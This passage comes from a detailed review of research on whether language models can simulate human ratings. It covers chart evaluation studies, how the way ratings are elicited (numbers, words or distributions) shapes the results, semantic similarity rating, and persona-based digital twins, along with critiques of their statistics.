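After seeing these results, Shao and colleagues suspected that the model did best on findings that seemed obvious, so they asked five visualization researchers how predictable each finding was. None of the five was a co-author or had read the papers, and all had run user studies and had more than three years of experience. In a 40-minute interview, each expert saw the materials and relevant background for every experiment, but not the original researchers' hypotheses. For each experiment, they could predict the result with high confidence (3) or medium confidence (2), or decline to predict (1).

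The researchers then lowered an expert's confidence score to 1 if the expert's prediction contradicted the original hypothesis or, where there was no hypothesis, if the expert dissented from the others. They averaged the five scores and rounded the average to high, medium or low. The result measures agreement among the experts as well as how sure each one felt.

The table lists the 17 conclusions with these averages. It also shows whether the original researchers had predicted each one correctly.

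| Experiment | Finding in people | Expert confidence | Original prediction | Simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | Area charts get lower ratings for finding highs, lows and trends | High (2.93) | None | Agree |
| Time series | Area charts do very well for comparing totals | High (2.80) | None | Disagree |
| Fit estimation | Noise lowers the perceived fit | High (2.60) | Right | Agree |
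| Fit estimation | Ratings fall faster at low noise | Medium (2.20) | Right | Disagree |
| Fit estimation | Off-centre points lower the perceived fit | Medium (2.20) | Right | Partly agree |
| Fit estimation | Off-centre points matter much less than noise | Low (1.40) | None | Agree |
| Missing data | For averages, confidence is highest with missing points left out | Medium (1.80) | Partly right | Partly agree |
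| Missing data | For trends, the versions do not differ | Low (1.40) | Wrong | Disagree |
| Timelines | Horizontal lines are easiest to read | High (3.00) | Right | Agree |
| Timelines | Circles and spirals do not win even for recurring events | Medium (2.47) | Wrong | Partly agree |
| Timelines | Preferences by task are mixed | Low (1.42) | None | Disagree |
| Textures | Maps filled with icons are least appealing | Low (1.40) | None | Disagree |
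| Textures | Ratings relate to the distribution of word-scale answers | Low (1.20) | None | Disagree |
| Textures | Plain fills are more readable in bar charts, less so in pie charts | Medium (1.80) | Partly right | Partly agree |
| Textures | Icons beat geometric patterns for appeal in bar charts, but not clearly in pie charts | Medium (1.90) | Partly right | Disagree |
| Axis limits | Values near the top of a chart seem larger | High (2.80) | Right | Disagree |
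| Axis limits | Turning the axis upside down reverses the effect | Medium (1.60) | None | Disagree |

The simulated ratings fully agreed with people on 3 of the 5 high-confidence conclusions and on 1 of the other 12. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliance on general knowledge about charts. It combines basic information from the image with the prompt and what its training text contained about such charts. That would be enough to reproduce a broad, widely expected finding, but not one that depends on a visual detail or a quirk of perception.

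### Study III: changing the images, the prompt and the knowledge

If the model relies on general knowledge, altering the image should make little difference to its ratings. Shao and colleagues tested this by turning the time-series charts grey. GPT-4V gave similar scores, and its explanations didn't mention the grey or any colour. A team choosing between two colour schemes has reason to be wary of such ratings. But nobody asked people to rate the grey charts, and their ratings might not have changed much either, because a grey heatmap still shows its values by lightness.

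Next the researchers removed the images from the missing-data experiment. With the original wording, the model's scores became more extreme and were completely wrong. For estimating averages, every score for the chart without the missing points fell below 3. The researchers then cut the details of the data and charts from the prompt and asked about the task in general terms. This time the model put the options in the right order, giving an average of 3.85 to leaving the points out and 3.6 to plain estimates. These results were closer to people's ratings than those it gave with the real materials.

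The model wrote in its explanation that leaving the points out "will make users feel more reliable, although this may be overconfident", which is similar to how Sarma and colleagues had interpreted their results. Shao and colleagues suspected data pollution, their term for published findings leaking into the training data. This was possible because all the original experiments were older than GPT-4V's latest training data. The correct answer might also have come from general knowledge about missing data. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but either way, the answer didn't come from looking at the charts.

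Shao and colleagues consider the problem less serious for their main results, because the model did poorly when it saw the real images. They even see a benefit, since a model that has learned earlier findings may give useful answers about everyday charts. That argument is reasonable for a designer who wants to know what research has established, but not for one testing something new.

The wording of a prompt could also bring out a stereotype. When GPT-4V was told only what type of events a timeline contained, it still preferred horizontal lines in 92% of answers. When asked to compare three types of events, it rated circles and spirals best for recurring ones. The original researchers had expected this result, but results from human participants had not supported it. The model gave the same answer with and without the images. Naming the variable of interest to clarify a prompt can apparently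 make a model give the stereotyped answer.

The last experiment automated the repair from Study I. A second model searched the web for information about each kind of chart and stored it in a database. For each sentence of GPT-4V's plan, a program found the passage closest in meaning and added it to the prompt. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is a common way to give a model facts it lacks. One passage included the rule that the size of a parent block equals the sum of the blocks below it, which corrected the faulty step.

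Without retrieval, the icicle plot never came first for comparing totals. Retrieval from the web raised its share of first places to 19.0% in the confidence ratings and 20.7% in the ease-of-use ratings, but another chart still came first about four times out of five. When Shao and colleagues used a book on the psychology of visualization instead of the web, retrieval failed, partly because the book's passages did not match the descriptions of the charts.

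### Trying out a new condition

Shao and colleagues also tested simulated ratings as a way to plan an experiment. Reimann and colleagues had shifted points by at most 0.75 times the noise level, which left some points on each side of the line. Shao and colleagues asked whether a shift of 0.99, which puts almost all the points on one side, would have a larger effect.

Shao and colleagues recruited 38 people to rate nine scatterplots each, and excluded one who had answered carelessly. GPT-4V rated six of the plots together, 20 times. Across the four conditions compared, people gave the highest ratings to strongly shifted points with little noise (0.2), followed by centred points with more noise (0.4). Strongly shifted points with 0.4 noise and centred points with the most noise (0.6) tied for third. GPT-4V's ratings followed the same order, although the shift again affected them less than it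 affected people's. Its ratings were also higher, with averages between 60 and 90 on the axes of the published charts, compared with 40 to 70 for people.

This is the study's best evidence for a practical use, because the researchers checked the simulation against new human data. But the order was the same as in the original experiment, so anyone who had read that paper could have predicted it by assuming nothing would change, without using a language model. A harder test would change a setting until people's ratings reversed, and then check whether the simulated ratings reversed at the same point.

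### How strong is the link with expert confidence?

Three out of five is a much higher rate than one out of twelve, but the counts are small. If expert confidence were unrelated to agreement, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.05 by Fisher's exact test, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Shao and colleagues counted the noise effect as full agreement, which is debatable because the model hardly distinguished the two lowest noise levels, while people distinguished every pair. Counting it as partial agreement raises the probability to 0.19.

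The test also treats the 17 conclusions as independent, which they aren't. Conclusions from the same paper share images, instructions and a chart type, so a model that cannot interpret textures will match none of the four texture conclusions. Comparing conclusions only within the same paper removes this problem but leaves very little data. Only three papers had both high-confidence conclusions and other conclusions, and the model matched none of the conclusions in one of them. It matched the single high-confidence conclusion in both of the others, which would happen by chance one time in six.

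Another possible explanation is the age of the papers. The model fully matched four of the nine conclusions from the three oldest papers, published between 2016 and 2021, and none of the eight from the three newer papers. Four of the five high-confidence conclusions also come from the older papers. The model may have done better on the older papers because their conclusions were predictable, or because its training data contained more text about them, but six papers are too few to tell.

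Shao and colleagues also drew the idea from the same results they used to support it. They noticed that the model seemed to do well on predictable findings, and only afterwards interviewed the experts. That is a normal way to find a hypothesis, but confirming it requires new experiments, with expert confidence recorded before anyone runs the model. Shao and colleagues say that future work should consult more than five experts, and that their conclusions may not extend beyond OpenAI's models.

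The idea is still plausible, because experts and language models both draw on what people have written about charts, so they should tend to be right about the same well-known things. But the model fully agreed with the original researchers' predictions on only three of ten conclusions, so it was not simply repeating the experts' views.

### What the model adds when experts already know

A more practical comparison is how well the model and the original researchers each predicted those ten conclusions about people's ratings. The researchers were right about five, partly right about three and wrong about two. The model fully matched two, partly matched four and missed four. (The summary in the paper lists no hypothesis for confidence in estimating trends, but the text describes one, so this count includes it.) The model did better than the researchers only once, on timelines for recurring events,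 where it partly matched people. It did not fully match people on any of the five conclusions that the researchers got wrong or only partly right.

Ten conclusions are not many, and researchers may prefer to write down hypotheses they expect to confirm. But if simulated ratings are trustworthy mainly where experts are already confident, it may be enough to ask the experts. A confident expert learns little from simulated ratings that match their prediction, and when the ratings contradict it, the ratings may well be wrong. For example, the researchers who changed the axis limits correctly predicted the result, while the simulated ratings showed the opposite.

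Shao and colleagues suggest using the model to adjust an experiment whose results it has already matched, not to replace user studies. They say that simulated ratings always need checking against real users. A researcher could run a small pilot study with people, confirm that the simulated ratings agree, and then vary the noise level or another setting in simulation to look for a change large enough to be worth testing. The model can rate ten noise levels in minutes, which could help an expert who can predict that more noise will lower the ratings but may not know which levels will produce a visible difference.

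That would be valuable if the model got such details right, but in the fit experiment it got only the direction right. It put the sharpest drop between the second and third noise levels, so a researcher who chose levels on that basis would have spaced them badly.

A team with no expert could learn from simulated ratings that horizontal timelines are usually easiest to read, for example, but it would be less able to recognise when the model is wrong. Shao and colleagues warn that the model's human-like explanations may mislead novices. Their rule for when to trust the ratings depends on expert judgment, which such a team lacks.

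### Newer models

Shao and colleagues reran the fit experiment with GPT-4o, OpenAI's next major image-reading model. Its ratings varied less between sessions and differed more between conditions. Its curve fell faster at low noise, which brought it closer to the human one. Overall, though, the researchers judged its agreement with people to be similar to GPT-4V's. The later studies described below used even newer models but did not ask experts to predict the human results first, so they don't test the link with expert confidence.

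Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026), in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, compared GPT-4V with newer models. Ten people looked at 24 pairs of charts and chose the better chart in each pair or called them equal. Each model judged every pair ten times, with the same options. The models were AI judges, since the prompt asked for their own ratings and preferences. On a scale from 0 (answers split exactly as people's are) to 1 (no overlap), GPT-4V, GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored 0.29. With only 24 pairs, small differences between the models could easily have gone unnoticed, but the newer models showed no sign of a large improvement.

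The models were also too consistent. Their answers were less divided than the panel's on 21 to 24 of the 24 pairs. Bakshi and colleagues estimated that a predictor given accurate information about how divided people were would be less divided than the panel on only about 11 pairs. The model with the best score, Phi-4 Multimodal at 0.16, named the wrong chart type or none at all in 57% of its answers, and its erratic answers happened to look more like human disagreement.

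In one pair, for a question about which stocks had risen or fallen most, nine people chose a ranked bar chart, and so did the four larger models in every run. In another, for a question about which video game genres had dominated sales over the years, nine people preferred a stacked area chart, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose a heatmap all ten times. The heatmap gave a more precise answer but took more effort to read. The difference between the two pairs resembles the pattern in Shao and colleagues' study, where the model did better when there was an obvious answer.

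In a much larger test, *VisJudge-Bench*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,090 charts and dashboards from the web. Three crowd workers scored each one from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including accuracy, readability and colour, and three experts reviewed the scores and resolved disagreements. Twelve general models then scored 648 of the charts. GPT-5's overall scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.428 and were off by 0.553 points on average. GPT-4o had a larger average error, 0.610, but a higher correlation, 0.482, so it was better than the newer model at telling good charts from bad. For visual composition, the correlation was below 0.3 for every general model.

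These models were also AI judges, so the result doesn't show how well they would have predicted the ratings of ordinary users. Panda (2026), in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, comes closer to testing this, though with only three charts. People had rated their visual appeal at 3.02, 3.82 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Without a persona, Claude 4.6 Sonnet's averages were 4.00, 4.54 and 4.08, so people's favourite came second. When the prompt described a person with a given level of chart-reading skill, the model ranked the charts in the same order as people had, but its ratings were mostly too high. Panda writes that the model preserved the human ranking, but it did so only with personas.

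Newer models read charts more accurately. The data-science software company Posit (2026) reports that scores on bluffbench, a test with counterintuitive plots, rose sharply in spring 2026. This improvement might reduce failures like GPT-4V's with the grey charts, where it seemed to ignore the image. But accurate reading doesn't guarantee human-like ratings. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared how vision models and people group the marks in a chart, and found that a model that matched people on one task could differ sharply on another. People may also judge the same value differently depending on whether it appears near the top or bottom of a chart, while a perfectly accurate reader would not.

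Training on human ratings helped more than choosing a newer general model. Xie and colleagues trained a small open model on 2,163 of their human-scored charts, and its correlation with the human scores on the test charts rose from 0.341 to 0.687. The trained model did worse on dashboards, where the correlation was 0.375. They also had both versions of the model give feedback to a chart-drawing program. The untrained version's feedback lowered the charts' average quality score by 2.4 points out of 100, while the trained version's feedback raised it by 6.1.

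## Asking the model for a rating: numbers, words or distributions

The same model can rate the same thing quite differently depending on how the prompt asks for the rating. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play consumers and say how likely they were to buy new personal care products. Its ratings averaged 2.96 when it had to answer with a number from 1 to 5, and 3.77 when it answered in words that a program then turned into ratings. The human average was 4.0. Shao and colleagues mostly asked for numbers, so the format may have caused some of the disagreements they found.

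### Asking for a number

A single number is the easiest answer to collect because the reply is very short and a script can read it, but the numbers tend to cluster on a few points of the scale. In the product study, GPT-4o usually answered 3, sometimes 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most people answered 4 or 5.

On long scales, language models favor certain numbers partly because they pick a likely next piece of text, and some numbers are far more common in text than others. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that "25 percent" appears about 5 million times in one large collection of training text, against about 1 million for 24 or 26 percent. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the probabilities inside two open models as they rated their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. Among the five most likely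 tokens, multiples of five had more than 92% of the probability.

A model may favor 3 on a five-point scale because the prompt says too little about the person to rule out a good or a bad opinion, which makes the middle a low-risk guess. This is a likelier explanation than a preference for round numbers, which can't account for the choice of 3. If 3 is the most likely answer for every simulated person, the model may give it for nearly all of them, even if many real people would answer differently. Models also often choose the middle when they score texts. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that models put 44% to 67% of texts in the middle category for political leaning, depending on the scale, compared with 19% in the human labels.

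Changing the numbers on the scale can change the result too. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) tested unusual scales with GPT-5 mini as an AI judge. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 58.5% of its scores were exactly 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. Ordinary scales cause trouble as well. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, models rating toxicity on a scale centred on zero tended to give non-toxic texts a 0, although the lowest point was meant for those texts. A team should therefore give the model exactly the scale that people will see, rather than convert scores from another scale afterwards.

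Licht and colleagues discuss a possible remedy for bunching, which is to average the scale points, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If 3 has a probability of 0.6 and 4 has 0.4, the weighted rating is 3.4, whereas picking the more likely number always gives 3. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many providers show only for the few most likely tokens.

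### Asking again, and changing the options

Another way to get a spread of ratings is to ask the same question many times and treat the replies as a sample. This works only if the model's probabilities resemble the distribution of human opinion, and they are usually far too concentrated. Raising the temperature doesn't help much. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives 3 a probability of 98% and 4 a probability of 2%, raising T from 1 to 1.5 increases the share of 4s to about 7% but still produces no 1s, 2s or 5s.

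In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), repeatedly asking a model to name one travel destination produced almost no variety at a temperature of 0.2 or 1.0, but a single request for a whole distribution produced 34 or 35 destinations. Maier and colleagues also found little difference between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, low temperatures improved agreement with people.

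The order and labels of the options can matter more. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting an answer from ten open models, using four political surveys from the United States and Germany and 32 million simulated answers. They presented the options in the original or reverse order, and as full text or with labels such as A, B and C. They then measured how often a simulated person gave the same answer in all four versions, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. When the models had to choose one option, agreement was 0.74 for the larger models (32 to 70 billion parameters) but 0.18 for those with 1 to 3 billion, so the smaller models' answers depended mostly on the order and labels. Reading the answer from the probabilities of the first token gave an agreement of 0.27 even with the larger models.

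A study can easily measure this effect by running every question with the response scale in both orders. If reversing the scale changes the conclusion, the simulation doesn't support it.

### Asking for a distribution

A prompt can also ask the model what share of a group would choose each option, such as 5% for 1, 10% for 2 and so on. Ahnert and colleagues asked for these percentages for each simulated person and averaged them. Of the eight methods, this one best matched groups' answers overall, but having the model choose a single option was generally better for predicting individuals' answers.

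Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the percentages models stated with their token probabilities on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They measured the spread of answers with entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly divided. Entropy averaged 0.77 for human answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages, and only 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities. The stated percentages were slightly too even, but much closer to the human spread than the token probabilities were. They were no better than token probabilities at identifying the most popular answer. On 37% of questions, the model gave the highest percentage to a different answer from the one it would have given if asked to choose.

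Percentages that are too even can also score well by accident. When one model was not told which country to answer for, its stated percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than opinion in 64 of the other 65 places, though its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion happened to be almost evenly divided, so even percentages were close to it.

Having the model state percentages and then draw individual answers from them adds another source of error. *Sample What You Say* (2026) gave models the exact probability of every option, but without special training their draws didn't follow those probabilities. A researcher who needs individual answers can have a script draw them from the model's stated percentages.

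*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) tested stated probabilities on questions that let people tick several options. Doudkin, who works at the company Minds AI Labs, asked panels of up to 500 simulated respondents either to tick options or to state the chance of ticking each one. In the three surveys suited to a direct comparison, about half of the options (66 of 128, counting each model separately) received no ticks. With two of the five models, for example, no simulated American reported visiting an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents did. In the two surveys that didn't limit the number of ticks, asking for chances instead reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points.

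In the third survey, which allowed at most two ticks, two of the three models gave chances that added up to 620% and 760%, compared with 192% for people's ticks. These models also had larger errors than when they ticked answers. Scaling the totals down fixed this. The percentages for a five-point rating must also add up to a fixed total, 100, so a script should check that they do.

Doudkin also asked the models directly what share of the population would tick each option, without simulating respondents. The average error was 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the simulated panels that ticked options, and the direct question did better in all nine comparisons. Someone who needs only the distribution for a whole population may not need simulated respondents.

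### Reasoning before rating

In tests by Ahnert and colleagues, letting a model reason before it answered did not consistently improve simulated survey answers, although it often improves a model's mathematics. With the two models that can produce long reasoning by default, reasoning sometimes made the simulated answers match those of human groups less closely. On the one survey with a five-point scale, writing out a reason before choosing an option improved the prediction of individuals more than any other method, but the gain over token probabilities was small (0.052 on an accuracy score from 0 to 1).

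Written reasoning can still help researchers find mistakes, as it did with the icicle plot in Shao and colleagues' study, but a sensible explanation doesn't show that a rating is right.

### Semantic similarity rating, step by step

Maier and colleagues developed semantic similarity rating to avoid asking the model for numbers. The model answers in words, and a separate program compares the answer with reference statements, one for each point on the scale.

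The comparison uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The program computes the cosine similarity between the answer's vector and each reference statement's vector:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and smaller the further apart they point. If s₁ to s₅ are the five similarities and s_min is the lowest of them, the probability of rating r is:

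p(r) = (s_r − s_min) / [(s₁ − s_min) + (s₂ − s_min) + … + (s₅ − s_min)]

Suppose a simulated respondent says of a new toothpaste, "I might try it, but it costs more than I usually pay." The table uses invented statements and similarities.

| Rating | Reference statement | Similarity | Minus the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I would never buy this. | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | I probably wouldn't buy this. | 0.54 | 0.04 | 20% |
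| 3 | I might or might not buy this. | 0.58 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 4 | I'd probably buy this. | 0.56 | 0.06 | 30% |
| 5 | I'd certainly buy this. | 0.52 | 0.02 | 10% |

The mean rating is 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.3. Subtracting the lowest similarity is essential because even opposite statements about buying something have similar vectors. Without this step, all five probabilities would lie between 19% and 21%, and almost any answer would get a rating near 3.

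Maier and colleagues repeated the calculation with six sets of reference statements and averaged the six distributions to make the result depend less on any one wording. They then averaged the results across all respondents. If a second person's answer gave 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with a mean of 4.0, the average distribution for the two people would be 0%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 25%, with a mean of 3.65.

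Some of the spread in the result comes from the formula rather than from differences between respondents. If 200 simulated people all gave the toothpaste answer above, the panel would still show ratings from 2 to 5, as if they disagreed. The spread also depends on the formula's settings. Maier and colleagues describe one, not used in their main results, that squares the differences before dividing. It would raise the probability of a 3 from 40% to 53%. A realistic distribution is therefore weaker evidence of realistic respondents than it seems.

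### The trial on 57 products

The trial used 57 surveys, each about a different idea for a personal care product. The surveys had 9,300 American participants, with 150 to 400 in each, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy the product. For each participant, the researchers prompted GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash with the person's known details, such as age, gender and income, showed it the same product slide, and collected two answers.

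They judged the results with two measures. One, distribution similarity, is 1 minus the largest gap, at any rating, between the share of people and the share of simulated respondents who gave that rating or lower. If 30% of people but 90% of simulated respondents gave a 3 or lower, and that was the largest gap, the similarity would be 0.4.

The other measure, correlation attainment, shows how well the simulation reproduces which products people prefer. The researchers randomly split each survey's participants into halves and correlated the products' average ratings in one half with those in the other. They also correlated the first half's averages with those from a simulated sample of the same size. After 2,000 splits, they divided the average human–simulated correlation by the average human–human one.

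The table gives the results with product images. In the middle method, a fresh copy of the same model read the written answer and chose a number.

| Model | Method | Correlation attainment | Distribution similarity | Average rating (people: 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct number | 82% | 0.26 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4o | Words, rated by the same model | 85% | 0.72 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o | Words, semantic similarity rating | 90% | 0.88 | 3.77 |
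| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Direct number | 80% | 0.39 | 3.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Words, rated by the same model | 92% | 0.59 | 3.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Words, semantic similarity rating | 91% | 0.80 | 3.51 |

These are the source of the headline results, 90% of human test–retest reliability and a distribution similarity above 0.85, although only GPT-4o exceeded 0.85 here. Semantic similarity rating greatly improves the distributions, but its advantage in ranking products is smaller and less reliable. When GPT-4o received a text description instead of an image, direct numbers reached 90% of human test–retest reliability and semantic similarity rating reached 83%. A team that only wants to shortlist products could reasonably start with direct numbers.

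The 90% attainment means that the simulation predicted people's preferences nearly as well as a second group of 75 to 200 people per product would have. A perfect prediction would score above 100%. Human averages contain random error, and the correlation between two halves includes the error of both. A perfect prediction of the true averages would have no error of its own, so it would correlate better with one half than the other half does. If the halves correlated at 0.64, for instance, the perfect prediction would reach √0.64 = 0.8, an attainment of 125%.

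High distribution similarity is also easy to reach in this trial, because people's average ratings differed little between products. When GPT-4o received text descriptions but no details about the person, its similarity rose from 0.84 to 0.91 while its attainment fell from 83% to 47%. Its distributions were closer to the human ones but much less useful for predicting which products people preferred. Neither measure shows whether a simulated respondent gave the same answer as the person it was based on.

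For comparison, Maier and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning program on half of the surveys, using people's details and each product's category, price tier and source. It reached an attainment of 65% and a similarity of 0.80 on the other half. The program couldn't use the product descriptions, so the language models apparently got useful information from them.

The most important weakness is that the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the statements might do worse on others. They tried new statements for a second question, how relevant the product was, with the same participants and products. Semantic similarity rating reached 82% attainment on that question, while having Gemini rate its own text reached 91%.

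Seven of the nine authors work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and two for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products, so both companies could benefit from a cheap replacement for consumer surveys. The company that supplied the surveys is unnamed, as Research Live's *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study* points out.

### When a model rates its own text

Having the same model write an answer and then rate it is simpler than using embeddings, but the model might misjudge its own writing. Vera Pichardo's *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tested this with 345 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, each to express a given rating from 1 to 5. Claude and a version of semantic similarity rating then each rated the answers without access to the intended ratings.

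Claude's ratings were 0.23 points too low on average, while those from semantic similarity were 0.08 too high. But Claude gave exactly the intended rating 73% of the time, compared with 50% for semantic similarity, and its errors had a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.87. When GPT-4o rated Claude's answers, its ratings were 0.15 points too low on average, with an error variance of 0.23. The low average and small variance therefore seem to come mostly from using a language model as the rater, and only slightly from a model rating its own text.

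The low variance is that of the errors, and smaller errors mean more accurate ratings, so this experiment doesn't support Vera Pichardo's interpretation that language models make ratings look artificially precise. Claude's rating is the better choice for a single answer, but bias matters more when answers are averaged. With these figures, and assuming independent errors, semantic similarity would give the more accurate average from about 15 answers onwards.

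Claude's bias could also distort a comparison between two designs, because it varied with the intended rating. It was close to zero for answers meant as a 1 or a 5, and −0.66 for those meant as a 2. Ratings would therefore drop more for a design that many people mildly disliked than for one that people loved or hated.

The wording of the reference statements made a large difference. In a pilot with 17 human-written answers, formal statements such as "I am very dissatisfied" gave the expected rating 53% of the time, while vivid ones about being frustrated and angry did so 82% of the time. With 69 answers on eight kinds of scale, the method matched 90% of the expected ratings for satisfaction and 88% for purchase intent, but only 44% for trust and 33% for importance. Another company's embedding model improved the overall match rate, but not the rate for importance. One person set all the expected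 ratings, and each scale had only eight to ten answers, so the percentages are rough. Anyone using the method on a new scale could ask a few dozen people for both a comment and a rating, then check whether the program recovers the ratings from the comments.

### A test on sunscreen

Pandey and Jajoo (2026), both of the company Kairosity, provide an outside test with real respondents in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*. They asked 94 Indian women to rate three sunscreen ideas from 1 to 5, then used semantic similarity rating to predict each woman's ratings. Single prompts tended to produce moderate answers, so they had the model Gemma 4 answer as a sceptic, a balanced buyer and an enthusiast, and averaged the results. They also gave the model the woman's own comments on the other two ideas.

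The best version of the simulation was off by 0.867 points on average. A simple regression on the women's backgrounds and the product details, without any comments, was off by 0.863. The regression had the advantage of learning from other women's ratings, and the simulation was slightly better at predicting which ratings would be a 4 or 5. Still, a team with a small human sample would have gained almost no accuracy from the simulation. Pandey and Jajoo also found that the simulated answers often repeated a product's selling points as reasons to buy it. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, while a simulated respondent might count the natural ingredients in the product's favour.

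## Describing the people to be simulated: what personas add

In the sunscreen test, the prompt included each woman's comments on two other products, whereas Shao and colleagues asked for the ratings of an average user. Researchers have tried many other ways to describe the person whose rating a model should predict, from a few demographic facts to the transcript of a two-hour interview. More detail usually helps, especially when it relates to the question. Demographic facts alone are of little use for predicting how a particular person will answer, and they can make a model exaggerate the differences between groups.

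### From an average user to a trained model

Describing an average user takes no effort, and facts such as age, gender and income are easy to get from census tables and existing surveys.

A record of someone's earlier answers takes much longer to collect. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built a public dataset by asking 2,058 Americans 500 questions over four waves, which took each person 2.42 hours on average. More than half of the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered topics such as demographics, mental abilities, economic preferences and prices. Researchers often call a simulation based on such a record a digital twin. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, define its task as answering new questions as that one person would. They add that no set of answers fully captures a person, so every twin is incomplete.

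Interviews take about as much time. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, paid each participant $60 for a two-hour interview and a first round of surveys and experiments. Software asked the interview questions, but the payments to all 1,052 participants still come to about $63,000.

The most demanding option is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, in this case on people's answers. It requires computing power and a human dataset. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, Binz and colleagues trained their model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people. Toubia and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale, using the records of 500 people.

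### Two-hour interviews

The best evidence for detailed personas comes from Park and colleagues. Their AI interviewer asked people about their life stories and their views on current issues, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The researchers put each person's entire transcript, 6,491 words on average, into a prompt and asked GPT-4o how that person would answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

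The simulations matched 68.85% of people's answers, while people repeated 81.25% of their own two weeks later. The well-known figure of 85% accuracy is the first number divided by the second. The same ratio was 71% when the prompt contained only demographic facts. Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since we can hardly expect a simulation to match answers that people themselves change.

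But 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because many survey questions have one very popular answer. Park and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 and added a baseline that gives everybody the most common answer to each question. It was right 59.3% of the time, about 75% of people's own consistency in that version. They also replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 questions that closely resembled the interview questions. The table shows the new results.

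| Source of the predicted answer | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model with earlier survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned on participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Agents given demographic facts predicted people's answers barely better than guessing the most common answer. Agents given the interview closed half of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers, and agents given both the interview and survey answers closed two-thirds. Knowing which answers are popular can't explain those gains, so the detailed personas must have added information about individuals.

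Interviews were more effective than surveys in the 2024 paper, but the two did equally well in the revision. The change may be due to which survey questions were withheld. The first comparison withheld all questions in the same category as the one being predicted, whereas the second withheld only the questions in the current prompt, so answers to related questions could help.

Much of the interview was unnecessary. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A 25-minute interview might give slightly lower accuracy, because the shortened transcripts still drew on topics from a two-hour conversation.

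The interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and provided some basis for inferring about four in ten. For example, a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. The interviews helped less with questions to which they were less relevant. Participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Whatever the persona contained, the simulations' average errors were 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the error from predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28).

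How accurate simulated personality scores appear depends on whether accuracy is measured by correlation or by average error. With demographic facts alone, the simulated scores correlated at 0.73 with people's own, but their average error was 0.65 points, the same as if everyone had been given the sample average. Using interviews and survey answers together reduced the error to 0.47 points.

Park and two coauthors cofounded Simile, which develops such simulations, and a fourth holds shares in it. They collected the data before founding the company but revised the paper afterwards.

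### Two verdicts on the same digital twins

Toubia and colleagues' twins also looked successful at first. They were about 72% accurate, or 88% of people's own consistency, close to the result from the interviews.

Participants from the same group then took part in 19 new studies. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared their answers with those of their twins. The average correlation was only 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without any information about the person.

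Ahn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different scores the two teams used. Toubia and colleagues measured average accuracy, which can be high even if the prediction for everybody is just the item mean. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this test, the twins reached 89.0% of people's own consistency, while predicting the item mean for everybody reached 92.6%. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation within each question, where knowing the item mean doesn't help.

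### Splitting an answer into parts

A low correlation could mean that the twins lack information about people, or that people's answers are partly random. To find out, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They divided each answer into four parts:

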